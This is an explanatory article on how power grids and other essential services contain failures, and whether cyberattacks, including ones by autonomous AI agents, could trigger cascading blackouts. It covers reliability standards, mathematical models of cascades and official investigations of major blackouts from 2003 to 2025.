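# Could autonomous AI agents trigger cascading failures in critical infrastructure?

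## How power grids and other essential services are built to contain failures

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and organisations that supply a society with electricity, water, gas, communications and similar services. Engineers protect these services with engineered redundancy, which is the spare capacity, backup equipment and automatic protection that keep a service running after something breaks. Its main purpose is to prevent cascading failures, in which the loss of one component overloads or disables others and the damage spreads well beyond the original fault. Storms, worn-out parts and human mistakes cause faults every day, and this design nearly always contains them. Cyberattacks by AI agents would test it differently. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human direction. The claim examined here is that engineered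 redundancy would confine the harm such an agent could do, so that it might break something but the rest of the system would keep running.

Whether an autonomous AI agent could trigger a cascading failure depends on whether it can get into a utility's networks, whether it can then disturb a physical process, such as the flow of power through a substation, whether the disturbance spreads beyond the equipment where it began, and whether the service stays down.

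Breaking into a utility's network, disrupting a physical process, spreading the disruption and making it last each require separate evidence, but people often take evidence for one as evidence for another. Passwords stolen from a power company's office network show only that someone got in, though the headline may well suggest a blackout. An intruder who stops a pump on a laboratory bench has disrupted a physical process, but the test doesn't show that the disruption would spread through a grid. Large blackouts that began with a tree or a software fault show that disturbances can spread, but nobody had to break in to start them. The extent of a failure also doesn't determine how long it lasts, since a blackout across several states may end within a day or two while a single damaged site stays out of service for months. *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), a National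 Research Council study of deliberate attacks on the US grid, singles out large high-voltage transformers, for which spare parts are scarce.

### What happens when a generator or a line fails

The high-voltage network of North America consists of four interconnections. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the continent's reliability standards, compares each one to a single large machine in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). All the conventional generators in an interconnection turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 hertz (cycles per second). Frequency rises when generators supply more than customers use and falls when they supply less, so it continuously measures the balance between supply and demand. NERC compares this to a water utility, where pumps fill a tank,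 customers drain it, and operators must hold the level within tight limits.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into the 2003 blackout, gives two reasons why grids are hard to run. First, electricity can't be stored economically in large quantities, so generators must produce it at the instant of use. Batteries have since eased this constraint but not removed it. Second, operators can't direct electricity along a chosen path as a valve directs water. It divides among all the available paths according to their impedance, which is roughly their resistance to alternating current.

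Several layers of protection and control respond when something fails. In this table, the times for inertia and the three kinds of control come from NERC.

| Layer | What it does | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays and circuit breakers | Disconnect the faulty equipment | Tens of milliseconds |
| Inertia | Slows the change in frequency | 0–12 seconds |
| Primary control | Stops the fall in frequency | 10–60 seconds |
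| Automatic load shedding | Disconnects some customers to save the rest | Fractions of a second to seconds after frequency crosses a set threshold |
| Separation into islands | Splits the grid into independent parts | Seconds to minutes |
| Secondary control | Returns frequency to normal | 1–10 minutes |
| Tertiary control | Rebuilds the reserves | 10 minutes to hours |
| Black start | Restarts a dead grid | Hours to days |

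Interconnections lose generators daily, according to NERC. When a large one fails, relays (devices that detect abnormal electrical signals) open the circuit breakers around it. The remaining generators must deliver more power than the steam or water driving them provides, so they draw the difference from the energy stored in their spinning mass. They slow down, and so does every motor connected directly to the grid, which reduces demand a little. Each generator's governor, a speed control similar to a car's cruise control, senses the drop and lets in more steam or water. In one case NERC plots from the western interconnection, the grid's frequency, which falls as generators slow, reached its lowest point about ten seconds after the loss.

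Governors stop the frequency from falling further but don't return it to 60 hertz. Computers in a control centre do that by collecting readings from across the area, typically every two to six seconds, and signalling power stations to raise or lower their output. Operators then ready other plants to restore the reserve before the next failure.

When a transmission line goes out of service, its power shifts to parallel lines in a fraction of a second. The extra current heats those lines, which makes them stretch and sag. If one sags into a tree, it short-circuits and a relay correctly disconnects it, so the remaining lines have to carry the load of both. Operators interrupt this sequence by changing which generators run, and they give lines a higher emergency rating to allow time for that. But the Task Force notes that instability can develop within a few cycles, each a sixtieth of a second,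 which is too fast for any human to respond.

If reserves fall short, relays shed load by disconnecting preselected blocks of customers until demand matches what the generators can still supply. In an extreme disturbance, the generators may also fall out of step with one another, and the grid may then split into islands, each with its own frequency and surplus or shortage of power. An island with too little generation sheds more load or blacks out, while one that balances supply and demand can keep supplying its customers and later help restart its neighbours.

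If the whole grid shuts down, operators need a black start, which is a restart without outside power. Most large power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls before they can generate any, so restoration begins with the few that don't. Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) requires these stations to start up and energise part of the network within two hours of an instruction. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* requires the operator to have arrangements in place by 31 December 2026 to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all of Britain's demand within five days. These are planning targets, and recovery could take longer if the shutdown also damaged equipment or control systems.

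The connections that contain small failures in a power grid can also spread large ones. A utility that loses a generator can draw on its neighbours, and frequency falls less than it would in a small separate system. But the National Research Council also found that large synchronous networks are vulnerable to large cascades under some conditions. Splitting them into smaller regions would limit how far a failure could spread, but it would be expensive and would remove much of the automatic help from neighbours.

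Protection involves a similar trade-off. Changes that make a relay better at acting on real faults usually make it worse at ignoring conditions that only resemble them. Adding relays makes it more likely that one will detect a fault, but also that one will disconnect a healthy line. The Council concluded that with millions of relays in service, some unnecessary operations are unavoidable, and they have helped to cause several large blackouts.

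### The N-1 criterion

The N-1 criterion makes these layers an obligation by requiring a grid to keep operating after the loss of any single major component. In North America, the rule covers the bulk electric system, which includes high-voltage generation and transmission but not local distribution. NERC's *TPL-001-5.1*, a mandatory standard in effect since July 2023, applies the rule to planning. It requires planners to simulate the loss of a generator, a transmission circuit or a transformer. The system must remain stable, without cascading or uncontrolled separation into islands, and no equipment may exceed its rating. Customers whose only supply ran through the lost component may lose power. Planners may not normally rely on disconnecting anyone else, and where the standard allows an exception, it caps the planned disconnection at 75 megawatts for US companies.

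After a power grid loses one component, operators must readjust the system within 30 minutes so that it could withstand the loss of another.

This test is stricter than its name suggests. According to the National Research Council, the simulations often combine a rare and severe type of short circuit with a critical location and peak demand. A grid that passes under those conditions will survive many double failures when demand is low. TPL-001-5.1 also covers some multiple failures, including a circuit breaker that sticks while clearing a fault and the loss of two circuits on the same towers. Planners may rely on load shedding in several of these cases, but they cannot accept a cascade in any of them.

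### Control networks, manual operation and safety systems

Utilities run two kinds of computer network. Information technology (IT) handles email, billing and other office work. Operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. An industrial control system (ICS) is the OT that runs one industrial process, for example at a substation or water plant. Within an ICS, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) directly operate pumps, valves or breakers.

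Engineers separate the office network from the operational technology (OT) network so that an intruder in the office network cannot reach the breakers. In North America, the NERC CIP standards, a set of mandatory security rules, govern much of that boundary on the high-voltage grid. Priorities also differ between the two networks. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), a summary of the NIST guide, puts availability first in most OT, ahead of confidentiality. An office can restart its computers overnight to install a security update, but a power station cannot do the same with the controller of a running turbine, so old software tends to stay in service for years.

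The layers of grid protection differ in how much they depend on communication networks. Inertia is a physical property of spinning machines, and a governor responds to the frequency at its own generator, so neither needs outside instructions. Secondary control depends on the control centre's computers and their links to power stations. A failure of those links would therefore slow a grid's recovery from the loss of a generator before it weakened the first response. The fastest protection may come to depend more on software as solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines replace spinning machines. This equipment connects through power electronics and has no natural inertia, so its designers imitate inertia with sensors and software, with what NERC calls varying degrees of success.

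Manual operation is the fallback when the computers fail or the staff no longer trust them. Dispatchers can telephone power stations, and crews can drive to a substation and work the breakers by hand, if the company still has enough trained people and the equipment still has hand controls. People cannot react quickly enough to stop a fall in frequency that reaches its lowest point in ten seconds, but they can shorten an outage by restoring supply while the control system is still unusable.

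Many plants also have a safety instrumented system that is separate from the control system. It has its own sensors and logic, and it shuts a process down when pressure, temperature or another quantity passes a dangerous limit, whatever the ordinary controller is doing. It protects people and machinery rather than supply, so customers may lose service even when it works perfectly.

Water, gas and telecommunications differ from electricity in how much slack they have and how operators isolate faults. Water and gas networks do not have to balance supply and demand from second to second. Water towers and the gas already under pressure in a pipeline can cover a shortfall, often for hours, and operators can close valves to isolate a damaged section. Recovery can be slower than for electricity, because a water utility must flush and test a contaminated system, and a gas company that has lost pressure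 may have to visit each building before it can safely restore supply. Telephone and data networks can route traffic around a broken link, which a grid operator generally cannot do with power, but their equipment needs electricity and often shares software. The grid also depends on gas, and TPL-001-5.1 lists the loss of a large pipeline that feeds gas-fired power stations among the extreme events for planners to consider.

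### Why redundancy depends on independence

Backups multiply safety only when they fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent components fail for the same reason, can undo this benefit, as Rausand and Lundteigen teach safety engineering students in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*.

Take two backup generators, each of which fails with probability 0.01 when someone needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 occasions. Now suppose that 10% of failures have a shared cause, such as a batch of bad fuel that went into both tanks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes a simple way to calculate this in its handbook for risk analysts, the beta factor model. It splits the total failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a common-cause part, βQ, where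 β is the shared fraction. For two backups:

P(both fail) = ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ = 0.009² + 0.001 ≈ 0.0011

The result is about eleven times higher than if the generators failed independently, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of it. A third generator of the same kind hardly helps. If failures were independent, all three would fail together about once in a million occasions, but in the model they still do so about once in a thousand. Cutting the shared fraction of failures from 10% to 1% lowers the probability of losing both generators in a pair to about 0.0002, so making backups different from one another can help more than adding more of them.

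The beta factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables the whole group at once. The NRC's plant models use a more detailed method that gives separate weights to the failure of two components, three components and so on, with fractions estimated from operating records. Analysts group components that share a mission, manufacturer, maintenance routine or environment. Using different types of equipment does not always prevent common-cause failures. In 1998, electric and steam-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee suffered a common-cause failure because the packing failed in both types.

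The records are also thin where a cyberattack would matter most. The NRC's analysts mostly confine their groups to redundant parts within one system of one plant, partly because they have so little data on larger groups. No comparable data support a value of β for thousands of identical controllers that run the same software at dozens of companies. *Surfing the Wave* (Stockton, 2025), a study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes the problem for a grid with millions of small solar and battery installations. An attacker would have to disable many more targets, but a weakness common to many installations could halt their production in several regions at once. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends redundant systems in case AI tools that help run the grid fail, which is sound advice as long as the backup does not depend on the same model or data.

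N-1 also assumes that failures are independent, because engineers designed it for accidents and weather. When equipment fails by chance, two large, unrelated losses rarely happen within the same half hour, and the 30-minute allowance for readjustment reflects that. An attacker can time losses to coincide, and may deliberately look for shared causes. TPL-001-5.1 lists "a successful cyber attack" only as an extreme event, alongside wildfires and hurricanes. Planners study the effects of such events but do not have to guarantee that the grid survives them. In a white paper, NERC (2023) proposed a framework for including cyber threats, particularly coordinated attacks, in transmission planning studies. The trade publication Utility Dive quoted NERC's admission that standard industry practice does not generally include studies of how a coordinated cyberattack would affect reliability.

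The National Research Council thought some movement towards a stricter rule was probably warranted, though it expected high costs and less capacity to move power between regions until companies built more lines. It advised against requiring grids to withstand more than two simultaneous losses without first carefully assessing the costs and benefits. Such an assessment is difficult because the industry has no standard metrics for the resilience of generation, transmission or distribution, as the National Academies observed in a later study.

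## What mathematical models say about how failures spread

The N-1 criterion deals with the first failure, and the beta factor model deals with failures that share a cause. A cascade differs because each failure changes the load on the parts still working. Some researchers study cascades by looking for statistical patterns in records of past outages, without modelling the physics. Others simulate a grid, remove some of its parts and calculate what fails next.

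### The sizes of blackouts

Large blackouts happen much more often than they would if components failed independently. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) examined 427 blackouts on NERC's list for 1984 to 1998, about one every 13 days. Utilities had to report an incident if, for instance, more than 50,000 customers lost power for at least an hour. Blackout size had a heavy tail whether measured by power lost, energy not delivered or customers affected, which means that the probability of a blackout falls only slowly as its size grows.

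Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, added four more years of records and found that the number of blackouts above a given size roughly halves each time the size doubles. About a tenth of the blackouts above a given size are therefore more than ten times that size. If failures were independent, blackout sizes would be closer to an exponential distribution, in which only about one in 8,000 of the blackouts above the average size would exceed ten times the average. Because cost rises at least roughly in proportion to size, the rare large blackouts can account for as much of the expected loss as the frequent small ones, or more.

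Weather triggered about half of the 427 blackouts that Carreras and colleagues studied, and leaving those out hardly changed the shape of the distribution of blackout sizes. How far a failure spreads therefore seems to depend more on the state of the grid than on what started it. That is the main reason to think that records of blackouts caused by storms and worn-out equipment are relevant to cyberattacks. The comparison is loose, though, because attackers can choose which parts of the grid to hit.

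### Why grids drift towards stress

Carreras and colleagues took their explanation from physics, where it is called self-organised criticality. As sand falls onto a pile grain by grain, the slopes steepen until they stay near the angle at which they slide, and from then on slides of every size occur. On a grid, growing demand corresponds to the added sand. It rose by about 2% a year in the period they studied. After each blackout, engineers strengthen the parts involved, while demand keeps rising everywhere else. While a grid's margins are wide, blackouts and the upgrades that follow them are rare, so growing demand narrows the margins until both become frequent. The researchers suggest that demand growth and upgrades together hold a grid close to the loading at which large cascades become likely.

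The risk of a large cascade can rise sharply once load passes a threshold. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2004) used a simple model of 1,000 identical components, each of which adds a little load to all the others when it fails. When the average load was 60% of the level at which a component fails, large cascades were very rare. At 80%, the number of failures had a heavy tail. At 90%, there was an 80% probability that all 1,000 components would fail. Real grids are less uniform, so these percentages don't apply to them, but more realistic simulations of power flow also showed a threshold rather than a steady rise in risk.

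In a simulated power grid that evolved through growth and upgrades, better control of small overloads reduced the number of small blackouts but eventually increased the number of large ones, because the grid settled into a new equilibrium. Dobson and colleagues compare this to putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up and fuel a bigger one. They leave open how close real grids are to such an equilibrium.

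The heavy tail is better established than this account of its cause. Weron and Simonsen found that the intervals between blackouts do not follow the exponential pattern the sandpile model predicts. They also found that about 30% of blackouts occur in July and August, which the model doesn't explain. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) traces the tail to the sizes of cities, which have a similar distribution, and supports the argument with synthetic networks and the German transmission grid. If that is right, wider margins would make blackouts rarer but might not change the proportion of large ones. Models also differ in whether they produce blackouts of all sizes or only very small and very large ones. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues tried to reconcile these results in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) by varying how much overload the lines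 tolerate and the rules by which they fail.

### How failures multiply

A branching process is the simplest model of a cascade, and researchers in other fields use it for epidemics and family trees. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, with an average of λ (lambda), and each of those does the same. One initial failure then leads to λ failures at the next stage, λ² at the stage after that, and so on. As long as λ is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

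1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

The expected total is 2 when λ is 0.5 and 10 when λ is 0.9, so a small increase in λ adds far more expected damage when λ is close to 1. When λ is below 1, every cascade eventually stops, though some grow large first. When λ is above 1, a cascade may still stop by chance, but otherwise it grows until no components are left to fail. When λ is exactly 1, the model also produces a heavy tail, in which doubling the number of failures divides the probability by about 2.8. This roughly agrees with the North American blackout records.

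The model does not represent electricity, as *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) acknowledges. Its advantage is that λ can be estimated from records utilities already keep. *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) did this for a regional grid with about 200 lines. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) used ten years of records from a North American utility. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) used 14 years of records. All three studies treat a gap of more than an hour between outages as the start of a new cascade, and a gap of more than a minute as the start of a new stage within a cascade.

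| Study | Years of records | Line outages | Cascades | Average λ | Total outages per initial outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and Dobson | 9 | 396 | 226 | about 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Dobson and Carreras | 10 | 8,864 | 5,227 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| Dobson and colleagues | 14 | 10,942 | 6,687 | 0.28 | 1.4 |

These numbers are low, and 84% of cascades in the 14-year records never got past their first stage, which is what engineers design the grid to achieve. Grouping outages by time inevitably counts some coincidences as spreading. But when Dobson and colleagues assigned the same outages random times, λ fell from 0.28 to 0.08, so most of the apparent spreading is real.

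The average does not show that λ rises during a cascade, as each failure weakens the grid and makes the next more likely. Dobson and Carreras found that λ was 0.18 at the first step, then rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 before levelling off at about 0.75. At 0.75, an outage leads on average to three more. The late estimates are noisy because few cascades get that far, although the longest in the records ran to 110 stages. The researchers calculated that reducing λ at an early stage does more to prevent long cascades than the same reduction later.

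How far a cascade spreads also depends on the time of day and the weather. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, fitted a curve to the number of stages in each cascade in the 14-year records. According to the fit, about 0.5% of all cascades reach ten stages or more. The share rises to 1.0% in the afternoon peak and to 3.7% during storms, which is about nine times the rate in calm weather.

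An attacker who disabled a single line at random would therefore probably achieve very little. The effect of several simultaneous failures is harder to judge. In a branching process, each failure spreads independently, so five initial failures lead to five times the expected total from one. On a real grid the total could be higher, because the failures shift load onto the same surviving lines and because N-1 only guarantees that the grid survives the first failure. The estimates of λ also come from grids whose relays and operators were mostly working normally, so none of them covers a grid where an intruder has interfered with either.

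The records also have gaps. Ren and Dobson had to leave out about 260 outages that occurred over two days because nobody had logged the times, even though such bursts are especially relevant. The 10-year and 14-year datasets may well overlap, so the evidence comes from very few grids. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) adds data from New York and looks at groups of lines that go out almost together, as protection acts. The group sizes also have a heavy tail, though it falls steeply. In one fit, groups with twice as many lines were about 17 times rarer. An initial disturbance therefore occasionally takes out several lines before any cascade begins.

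### Grids and the networks that control them

A power grid needs computers to control it, and those computers need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) studied how such mutual dependence affects the stability of both networks. The paper, published in its final form in 2010, led to a large body of research.

The model has two networks of equal size, and each node in one is paired with a single node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network. Removing some nodes of the first network at random disables their partners in the second. The second network then breaks into fragments, and every node cut off from its main part fails, which disables that node's partner in the first network. Failures keep passing between the two networks until no more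 nodes fail or none are left.

Two networks that depend on each other are much more fragile than either alone. A single random network needs an average of just over one link per node to keep a connected core, while the interdependent pair needs about 2.45. With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps its core until it has lost about 75% of its nodes, but the pair collapses after losing about 39%. A single network shrinks gradually, whereas the pair drops abruptly from nearly a third of its nodes still working together just before the threshold to practically none just after it. Highly connected nodes help a single network survive random failures, but they lose this advantage in the pair because they may depend on poorly connected nodes in the other network.

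This result is about connections, but a power grid's behaviour also depends on how power flows through them. In many topological models, which represent only the pattern of links, a failed node's load moves to its neighbours. Real power flows shift much more widely. In outage records, Dobson and colleagues found that 60% of the steps in a cascade led neither to a neighbouring line nor back to the same one, and that half of them covered more than 100 miles.

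In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and in a standard test network. They compared topological measures of the damage, which consider only how the grid is connected, with the size of the blackout in a model that calculates power flows. The two showed similar trends when averaged over many simulations, but were only mildly correlated in individual cases. Many disturbances that looked minor on the network map produced very large blackouts. They concluded that topological measures can mislead when used alone, and might lead to money being spent on protecting the wrong places.

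In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) modelled interdependent networks using power flows rather than the grid's topology alone. They found that closer links between the grid and its communications usually reduced the risk of cascading failure, because better information and control help to stop a cascade. Links increased the risk only in an extreme case where losing communications immediately shuts down power equipment. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) similarly reports that coupling makes the system more robust if a power station can keep running without its control unit, and less robust otherwise.

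Today's grids are mostly on the safer side of that line, because their first responses to a failure need no outside signal. But even the better models leave out an important case. They treat a control node as either working or failed, while an intruder could keep it running and make it issue harmful commands. A design that tolerates the failure of a controller may not tolerate this kind of attack.

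Links between grids can limit cascading failures or make them worse. In the model in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), a few connections reduce a network's largest cascades by letting it pass excess load to its neighbours. With too many connections, the neighbours pass back more load than they absorb. The National Research Council described much the same trade-off for real interconnections.

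### How unevenly vulnerability is distributed

Most grid components rarely take part in a large cascade. In *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), Yang, Nishikawa and Motter simulated overload failures in grids, including the Texas network, and found groups of components that tended to fail in the same cascades. Some of these "co-susceptible" groups were surprisingly large. If one member fails, the others are more likely to fail too, even when far apart. A model that spreads the risk evenly over all components would therefore misjudge how often very large cascades occur. *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (2018), a related study by the same researchers, found that across many operating conditions, only a small part of the North American grid was vulnerable to cascading.

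Components also differ in how much their failures spread. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) gives each component its own propagation rate and maps which failures tend to follow which. This map is quite different from a map of the grid's wiring.

This unevenness helps defenders, who can concentrate protection where it does the most good. It would also help an attacker who had an accurate model of the grid and its current loading, but researchers and regulators restrict such information. Hines and colleagues obtained their data through a controlled request to the US energy regulator and worked without actual locations. Dobson and colleagues changed the names and times in the one cascade they published as an illustration. Without this information, an attacker's targets would be closer to random, and most random failures do not spread.

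### Disturbing demand through consumer devices

An attacker can target the balance between electricity supply and demand without using a utility's networks. In 2018, Soltan, Mittal and Poor of Princeton University argued that someone who controlled enough internet-connected household appliances could suddenly change demand and cause large blackouts. Their simulations drew wide attention because household devices usually have much weaker security than a control centre.

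Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in 2019 with *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, which simulated a large North American grid with the protections a real one has, including automatic load shedding. In their simulations, such an attack could cut power to some customers and even split the grid into islands, but it was very unlikely to black out the whole system.

The two papers disagree more about what to include in the simulation than about the physics. Modeling a grid without protection shows the full size of the disturbance. Including protection shows how much of the disturbance still gets through, which is a better guide to a real grid, provided that the protection works as designed. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025), a simulation of the British transmission network, had similar results. The grid absorbed large sudden imbalances up to a threshold, beyond which it lost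 stability and failures could begin to cascade. Batteries reduced or prevented this effect, depending on their size and placement. These results suggest that engineered redundancy offers substantial but limited protection against manipulated demand.

### What recent simulations add

*Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (Titz, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent study. It used a model of the continental European grid that satisfies N-1 at every moment, then removed two circuits at a time, which N-1 does not cover. This was repeated about 1.1 billion times for each of several levels of carbon emissions. After each double failure, the program recalculated the flows and removed any overloaded lines, continuing until no overloads remained or the grid split.

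When the grid split, the most common outcome was no blackout, followed by a small one. Near-total blackouts, with more than 80% of demand unserved, were rare. But they were roughly 100 times more frequent in a system with no carbon emissions and no countermeasures, where power travels further and the grid has less inertia, than in one resembling the 2022 system. Medium-sized blackouts were unusual in every scenario, because an imbalance big enough to bring down most of the grid generally brings down all of it.

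The risk of near-total blackouts could be reduced fairly cheaply. Titz and colleagues estimate that adding enough inertia to bring it back to its present level would cost about €1.1 billion a year, even in the zero-emission system, and that reinforcing selected lines would cost less than €2.5 billion. Germany alone plans to spend tens of billions a year on transmission. But the new lines only help if operators hold the extra capacity in reserve. If traders use it to send more power over long distances, the risk may rise again, a drift that Carreras and colleagues described two decades earlier.

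Other work focuses on mechanisms that simpler models omit. *Nodal Braess's Paradox and Inertia Destabilization with Dynamic Node and Line Failures* (2026) models the motion of generators and allows both lines and nodes to fail, though half of its experiments use artificial networks not designed to resemble any particular grid. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) models how overloads and badly coordinated relays link one failure to the next, with the aim of recognising cascades early.

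Such omissions make blackout predictions less reliable. Dobson and colleagues wrote that simulations cover only some of the dozens of ways a cascade can plausibly spread. When they compared one well-established simulation with outage records from the north-western United States, it reproduced the long jumps between outages but produced too few short ones. The European model has similar limits, because it assumes that any island whose frequency changes faster than 1 hertz per second loses all power, and it does not calculate voltages, although voltage problems were the main trigger of the 2025 Iberian blackout.

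The models are more reliable about the conditions that favour cascades than about particular events. Simulations and outage records both show that large cascades are possible on a grid that meets its standards, and that heavy loading and several failures close together make them more likely. But the models' probabilities all assume that some components have already failed. Double failures like those Titz and colleagues simulated rarely happen by accident, so the results apply to cyberattacks mainly if an attacker could cause one reliably. That depends on the attacker's access and skill and on how control equipment behaves, none of which is included in a power-flow model.

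## What investigations of real blackouts and software outages found

Investigators of real blackouts start with the first fault, which is an assumed input in the models, and work out why the surrounding protection did not contain it.

A whole region can black out even though its grid showed no sign of strain beforehand. EPRG (2024), an energy policy group at Cambridge, lists seven blackouts in 2003 that together affected 112 million people. All seven began on transmission networks, none came from a shortage of power stations, and the grid was not under stress when any of them began. In one, the loss of a line in Switzerland led to a blackout of all of Italy except Sardinia. In models, large cascades tend to occur when grids are heavily loaded. That may still be right, but operators evidently can't always tell how thin their safety margins are.

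Official investigators have studied all five of the blackouts in this table.

| Blackout | First event | How fast it spread | Where it stopped | People affected | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | A power line touched a tree | An hour of separate failures, then most of the collapse in three minutes | Lines disconnected between the north-east and the rest of the eastern grid | About 50 million | Up to 4 days |
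| Europe, November 2006 | An operator switched off a line for a passing ship | Under a minute, about half an hour after the switching | The grid split in three and relays shed load in the western part | More than 15 million households | About 1 hour |
| Great Britain, August 2019 | Lightning | About 90 seconds | Relays shed load | More than 1 million customers | Within 45 minutes |
| Texas, February 2021 | Extreme cold | Hours to days | Operators shed load by hand | More than 4.5 million | Up to 4 days |
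| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Rising voltage | About 90 seconds | The French border | More than 50 million | About 16 hours or slightly more |

### North America, August 2003

About 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power on the afternoon of 14 August 2003. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

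The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that the grid met the N-1 criterion until an hour before the collapse. Demand was high that day, but operators had managed higher demand before. At 15:05, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 failures, including the loss of the line that failed moments later. That first failure should therefore have been harmless, provided that operators readjusted the system within 30 minutes.

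FirstEnergy's operators did not readjust the grid because they didn't know that anything had happened. The company, which ran the grid in northern Ohio, relied on alarm software to alert its control room when important equipment changed state. The software stalled shortly after 14:14. At 14:41 the server running it failed too, and the system automatically moved all its programs, including the stalled one, to a backup server, as designed. The backup failed 13 minutes later. This was a small-scale common-cause failure, because the backup protected against broken hardware but the fault was in software that both servers ran.

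Automatic pages alerted the company's technicians, who restarted the first server at 15:08, saw that its programs were running and considered the problem solved. The alarms were still frozen, but nobody checked with the operators. Most of the control system still worked and collected accurate readings. Neighbouring companies called to report lines in trouble, but the operators trusted their own out-of-date information and discounted the calls.

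Meanwhile, three 345-kilovolt lines short-circuited through trees that FirstEnergy had failed to trim. None was carrying more than its rated current. The regional coordinator could have caught what the utility missed, but without live data it did not notice that the grid no longer met the N-1 criterion. The Task Force concluded that shedding 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, even at a late stage, might have prevented the blackout.

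Once the cascade began, people had no time to intervene. At 16:05:57 another major line disconnected, and more followed across Ohio and Michigan. Between 16:10:36 and 16:13, automatic equipment and the physics of the grid produced thousands of events that cut power to much of the north-east.

Automatic protection caused much of the blackout's spread. Relays on several overloaded lines reacted as they would to a short circuit and disconnected the lines at once. The Task Force estimated that each line might otherwise have carried the overload for as long as 20 or 30 minutes before it sagged into something. Operators might have used that time to shed load. Other relays shed roughly 25,000 megawatts of load. But at least 265 power stations shut down, many of them too early for load shedding to work properly, because their owners had not coordinated the stations' protection settings with it.

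Protective relays also ended the cascade. According to the Task Force, relays on some long lines in Pennsylvania disconnected those lines before the power surges could spread further, which separated the failing north-east from the rest of the eastern grid. The rest of the grid had a small surplus of power and kept running.

### Europe in 2006 and Great Britain in 2019

Load shedding came too late or did too little in 2003, but it has stopped other cascades. On the evening of 4 November 2006, E.ON, which ran the high-voltage grid in northern Germany, switched off a line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass safely underneath. It did this several hours earlier than first planned, leaving neighbouring operators little time to check the effects. UCTE's *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, the final report by Europe's grid operators, gives two main causes: the grid no longer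 met the N-1 criterion after the switching, and the operators had not coordinated well enough.

Two companies were also using different limits for the same heavily loaded line, so E.ON's staff overestimated how much more it could carry. They tried to reduce the load by rearranging connections at a substation, without first calculating the effect, and the load rose instead. In its own report, E.ON blamed human misjudgement and ruled out technical failure, according to Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself* (2006).

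The line disconnected at about 22:10, and others followed within seconds. ERGEG, the European energy regulators' group, reports that the grid then split into western, north-eastern and south-eastern areas, each with its own imbalance. The western area had too little generation, so relays disconnected customers there, while the north-east had too much. More than 15 million households lost power, though Modern Power Systems credits the operators' quick response with preventing a Europe-wide blackout. Supply returned after about an hour, according to a statement to the European Parliament (2006). The grid split much as engineers intend, but the customers who lost power had no connection with the mistake in Germany.

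In Great Britain on 9 August 2019, a lightning strike on a transmission line led to a similar outcome. Protection equipment cleared the fault in a fraction of a second, as it does many times a year, but several generators disconnected when they should have stayed connected. *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*, from the engineering consultancy TNEI, puts the losses at about 500 megawatts from small local generators, 737 from the Hornsea One offshore wind farm and 641 from a gas-fired power station at Little Barford. The gas plant failed in stages. According to Current News' *Blackout investigation*, one turbine shut down because of high steam pressure about a minute after the lightning, and staff stopped another by hand half a minute later because they thought it unsafe.

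The energy regulator Ofgem's *Investigation into 9 August 2019 power outage* attributes the power cuts to two large losses of generation combined with the smaller local one. The losses came to nearly 1,900 megawatts, but the system operator held only about 1,000 megawatts of reserve. Companies that were paid to provide some of the reserve delivered about a quarter less than they had promised, though Ofgem didn't think full delivery would have prevented the cuts.

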